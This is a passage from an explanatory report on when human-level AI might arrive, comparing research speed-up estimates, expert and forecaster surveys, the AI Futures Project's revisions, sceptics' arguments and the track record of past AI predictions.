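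OpenAI's figures suggest that researchers value the agents and use them heavily. In October the median researcher's daily use would have cost $2,400 at OpenAI's customer prices, 62% more than in September. That comes to $600,000 over a year of 250 working days, which supports Erdil's prediction that AI would become expensive as it took on longer work. When asked how much of their team's computing power they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months, researchers gave a median answer of 30%. The question was hypothetical, but the answer implies that they value the agents about as much as a 1.4-fold increase in computing power.

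A constant speed-up in research would shorten a long wait for human-level AI but not eliminate it. Suppose human-level AI would take twenty years at the pace of 2024 and 2025. At twice that pace it would take ten years, and at METR's range of 1.3 to 3 times that pace it would take about seven to fifteen. For it to arrive within five years, research would have to run at least four times as fast as in 2024 and 2025 from now on.

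How much AI can speed up research depends on the work it doesn't speed up. If that work took a fifth of researchers' time before AI, research can go at most five times as fast, and twenty years of it would still take at least four, however capable AI agents become at the rest. The work most likely to stay slow is waiting for large training runs and deciding which ideas to test in them. Faster chips would shorten the runs, but choosing ideas needs the kind of judgement that, according to Newsroom America, models lacked when METR asked them to design evaluations. Reinforcement learning is poorly suited to teaching that judgement because it can take months to find out whether a research direction was good.

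## Comparing the result with expert forecasts and their record

The trends in computing, revenue and task length give dates from 2028 to the 2080s, depending on the growth rate and the target. Other people's forecasts are a useful check on any date in that range. Writing down an estimate before reading them helps, because a published number is hard to ignore. The estimate should be a probability by a particular year, such as 60% by 2040, since two forecasters can share a median and still disagree widely about the next five years.

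If an outside forecast is very different from the result, it may be about a different target, leave out some possible futures, or predate the best evidence. Any disagreement that remains after accounting for these differences is a reason to reconsider the result, and the better the forecaster's record, the stronger the reason.

### What researchers and forecasters expect

AI Impacts has asked AI researchers four times when the chance will reach 50% that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. The forecast was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in the latest round, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). AI Impacts published the latest round in September 2026, but the researchers answered in December 2024, before the models of 2025 and 2026 came out. It sent invitations to 19,874 email addresses of people who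 had published at six leading venues. About 10% replied, and 1,580 answers counted. The sample probably has too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which publish less at those venues than they used to.

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047. Because the question is about agreement, these dates include any time the panel would spend disagreeing about whether an existing system is AGI.

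The panel also forecast METR's 80% time horizon, which stood at 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median expert expected it to reach eight hours by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028. Reaching eight hours takes 2.4 doublings, which would happen between February and September 2027 at one doubling every four to seven months, so the experts expected the trend to slow sharply. They forecast 3.4 hours for the end of 2026, and the preview of Mythos reached 3 hours and 6 minutes while the survey was still open.

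A smaller poll in October 2026 gave much earlier dates. The news site Cybernews asked 103 researchers about AGI, which it defined as matching a well-trained person across a wide range of intellectual tasks. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), 22.3% thought it already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five years. Yet 52.4% thought it needed a fundamental breakthrough. At least 19 researchers must have said both that AGI needs a breakthrough and that it exists or is at most five years away. They evidently don't share the assumption, on which the argument for a long wait depends, that a missing discovery means decades.

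A graph in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* shows that the expected wait for AGI on Metaculus fell from about 50 years to about five within five years. But TechBullion's *AGI Predictions Have Compressed from 2060 to 2033 in Six Years* (2026) reports that in early 2026 the Metaculus community gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2029 and 50% by 2033, a wait of about seven years. The forecast date for an easier Metaculus question, about "weakly general" AI, also moved later between 2025 and 2026.

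### The AI Futures Project's return to 2027

The AI Futures Project became known in April 2025 for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over its own development in 2027. In December, the project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) moved the forecast for full automation of coding three to five years later, largely because the project expected AI to help less with research before that point. The new model's typical dates were May 2031 for an automated coder and July 2034 for superintelligence, according to 一色 (2026), *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*. In August 2026 the project shortened its forecasts only slightly.

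Five days after METR published its estimate of progress at Anthropic, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that AI able to replace all the human researchers at a leading company would probably arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slowed development. It gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

They calculated from METR's report that AI was progressing 1.7 times as fast as before. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at under 4%. Others had also underestimated the speed-up. Zvi notes that METR's own team had not expected much acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 for the year.

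The group then extended several trends, including Anthropic's automation index and its employees' reports of how much AI helps them. These gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. When it kept only the model runs that matched a speed-up of 1.7, the median date was February 2027.

But such a surprising estimate may be partly wrong. METR thought the total acceleration could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3, and a value near 1.3 would remove much of the surprise. Keeping only the model runs that match 1.7 treats an uncertain estimate as a fact. The simple extrapolations also rely heavily on evidence from one company, so their rough agreement is weaker support than it seems. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, thezvi accepts that forecasts should get shorter but puts the chance of such an AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and worries that some people are overreacting.

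| Forecast | Asked or published | Target | Date with a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts | December 2024 | Every task, better and more cheaply than people | 2042 |
| Metaculus | Early 2026 | AGI | 2033 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April to May 2026 | The 90th-percentile professional in every office occupation | 2050, if before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | April to May 2026 | The same | 2047, if before 2100 |
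| Cybernews | October 2026 | A well-trained person on a wide range of intellectual tasks | 2029 to 2031 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | All human researchers at a leading AI company | 2027, if nobody slows development |

### How the question changes the answer

AI Impacts also asked when machines would be able to do every occupation. In the latest round the date was 2098, 56 years after the date for every task. Occupations are made up of tasks, so a machine that could do every task could also do every occupation, and the date for occupations should not be later. Sarma and colleagues say the gap exists because full automation of labour also requires economic deployment. But the definition in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reports the first round, requires only that machines "could be built" to do the work. At least part of the gap therefore comes from how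 respondents react to the wording of the questions.

AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* reanalysed the 2023 answers and combined the two wordings, tasks and occupations. The median was 2073, compared with 2047 for tasks alone and 2110 for occupations alone. The reanalysis also took the median of people's answers instead of the average and fitted more flexible curves, so wording isn't the only difference. It found that the tasks result had received far more publicity. Quoting only the tasks date as the researchers' forecast leaves out the later date that the same survey produced for occupations.

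How the question is asked also matters. In AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, some researchers estimated the year when the chance would reach 50%, while others estimated the chance by a fixed year.

A median forecast also depends on its assumptions. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), which reports the answers of 2,778 researchers in the 2023 round, gives dates assuming that science continues undisrupted. Lifland and colleagues assume no deliberate slowdown. If a reader accepts a 50% chance before 2028 on that assumption, but sees a 30% chance of a slowdown that would rule out such an early date, the overall chance is 0.7 × 0.5, or 35%.

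The Forecasting Research Institute's median date of 2050 covers only futures in which AGI arrives before 2100. To include the others, multiply by the chance of arrival:

P(by 2050) = P(before 2100) × P(by 2050, given before 2100) = 0.80 × 0.50 = 0.40

The same calculation gives a 20% chance by 2039 and a 60% chance by 2065. If the chance rises steadily between 2050 and 2065, it passes 50% around 2058, eight years after the published median. For superforecasters, the chance is 40% by 2047.

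These results are approximate, because the product of a group's median answers need not equal the median of its members' own products. For example, three experts might give 99%, 80% and 40% for arrival before 2100 and, in the same order, 50%, 10% and 90% for arrival by 2050 if it happens at all. Multiplying the medians gives 40%, but the experts' own products are about 50%, 8% and 36%, with a median of 36%.

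Human-level AI is an easier target than the institute's AGI, so a forecaster who accepts the panel's numbers should give it more than 40% by 2050. Lifland and colleagues give 35 to 65% before 2028 for AI that can do all white-collar work, while the panel's numbers imply 20% by 2039 for the institute's AGI. The two targets are about equally demanding, so they can't explain the gap. The panel answered six months before METR's report, which may account for some of the difference. The rest is a disagreement about how much AI will speed up its own development.

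### Individual sceptics and their reasons

In surveys, Brooks usually predicts that human-level AI will take ten or twenty times as long as the next most pessimistic person expects. His *An Analogy For The State Of AI* compares deep learning to the early aeroplane, which went on to transform war, trade and travel. But reaching the Moon required rockets, however much wings and propellers improved, and Brooks believes that human-level AI is similarly out of reach of improvements to deep learning. He admits that he started with this belief and then found an analogy to fit it.

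He adds that nobody knows how strong the gravity is. If the Earth were four times as wide, chemical rockets might never reach orbit, and two hundred years ago nobody could have worked out whether they would reach the Moon. This supports uncertainty rather than confidence in a very long wait, because someone who doesn't know how hard a problem is can't rule out that it is fairly easy. As a reader pointed out under the essay, the analogy is also weak because there is nothing useful halfway to the Moon, whereas partial successes in AI can help researchers understand what is missing. Brooks wrote the essay around 2020, before large language models became widespread, but he was still sceptical in 2025, when he argued that today's humanoid robots would not learn to use their hands well.

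Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, has changed his tone more. In October 2025 he put AGI about a decade away. When an interviewer asked what was holding back coding agents, he answered, "Actually making it work," as FutureSearch (2025) reports. By December, new agents had impressed him so much that he compared their effect on programming to a magnitude 9 earthquake, according to Twyman in *Daily AI Report from D.C*. He changed his mind about coding agents within two months, though that doesn't amount to a new date for AGI.

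Yann LeCun still thinks language models lack the internal model of the world that human-level AI needs. If he is right, developers need another approach, and when human-level AI arrives depends on how soon someone finds one.

### What the record is worth

In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala studied 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. More than a third put it roughly 15 to 25 years after the prediction, and experts' dates looked much like everyone else's. Herbert Simon's forecast of 20 years and I. J. Good's of 23 both fall in that range, as do some of today's best-known forecasts. AI Impacts' date of 2042 was 18 years away when the researchers answered, and the institute's date of 2050 was 24 years away. People have found that distance plausible since the 1960s, whatever the state of the technology, though this doesn't make today's forecasts wrong.

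Predictions of imminent success have also done badly. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had graded five predictions by September 2026 and judged four of them wrong. AI did not make radiologists obsolete by 2021, write 90% of code by 2025, become smarter than any human by the end of 2025 or, in the tracker's judgement, join the workforce that year. The correct prediction was that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The tracker covers the most prominent predictions, so they aren't a fair sample of what forecasters think.

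Careful forecasters have made the opposite mistake about AI test results. In 2022, a tournament asked experts and superforecasters how well language models would do on three benchmarks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probabilities they assigned to the results that came true. The Forecasting Research Institute (2025) added the Olympiad result.

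| Result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU, questions from many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY, understanding long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

If the first three results were independent, the superforecasters' estimates would imply a chance of about 1 in 740 that all three would happen. But better language models raised all three scores, so the superforecasters made something closer to one large mistake than three separate ones. Although they had the best general forecasting records, they did worse than the specialists on every row.

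Some forecasts have held up well. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, predicted how AI would develop up to 2026. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* judges that he got nearly everything right, although American chip restrictions and AI's first victory over people at the board game Diplomacy came earlier than he predicted, and the wave of AI propaganda he expected never came. The blog's author worked with Kokotajlo on *AI 2027*, so this judgement is not independent.

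Forecasters who expected too much of AI were mostly predicting that it would take over whole jobs or surpass people in general, while those who expected too little were predicting test scores. Someone who has underestimated progress on benchmarks may therefore need to move their benchmark dates earlier, but not move their date for human-level AI by as much. The recent surprise at Anthropic doesn't settle which correction matters more, because the index behind METR's estimate also covers tasks that are easy to check.

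80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* finds that every group of experts it reviewed has shortened its estimates in recent years and that none is especially reliable. Repeated revisions in one direction suggest that forecasters have reacted too slowly to evidence. The next revision may still go the other way, as the AI Futures Project's did in December 2025.

### Planning on a wide distribution

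*Broad Timelines* argues that people should spread their probabilities over a wide range of dates instead of trying to decide whether the wait is short or long. Informed people disagree so much that anyone who gives a narrow range has to assume most of them are mistaken. Many of them are also very uncertain. When Forethought published the essay, Kokotajlo's most likely year for AI as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance that it would arrive by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to beyond 2050.

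Both kinds of uncertainty are large. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Karger, Murphy and colleagues, 2025) attributes roughly half of the total variation in forecasts to individual experts' own uncertainty and half to disagreement between experts.

One way to combine conflicting forecasts is to average their probabilities. If one forecaster gives a 50% chance before 2028 and another gives 2%, someone who trusts them equally should plan for a 26% chance. The right weights depend on how much trust each forecaster deserves, and a wide range of dates doesn't make every date in it equally likely.

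The essay's median forecast for transformative AI, meaning AI that would at least double the pace of scientific and technological progress, is 2038, with an 80% interval from three years to a hundred. That leaves about a 1 in 5 chance that it arrives within five years. A mayor told that a volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year should prepare for an eruption, and governments should likewise prepare for transformative AI to arrive early. They can't wait for experts to agree, because that may not happen until the technology is here.

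Long projects can still be worth starting. By the essay's estimates, a book that takes five years to have an effect has an 80% chance of doing so before transformative AI arrives, so it keeps about 80% of its expected value. If the chance of arrival within those five years were 60%, the book would keep only 40%, but it could still be the best choice if it was worth three times as much as the quickest alternative. If transformative AI arrives later, governments, leading companies and chip suppliers may have changed by then, so the essay recommends work that doesn't depend too closely on today's conditions.
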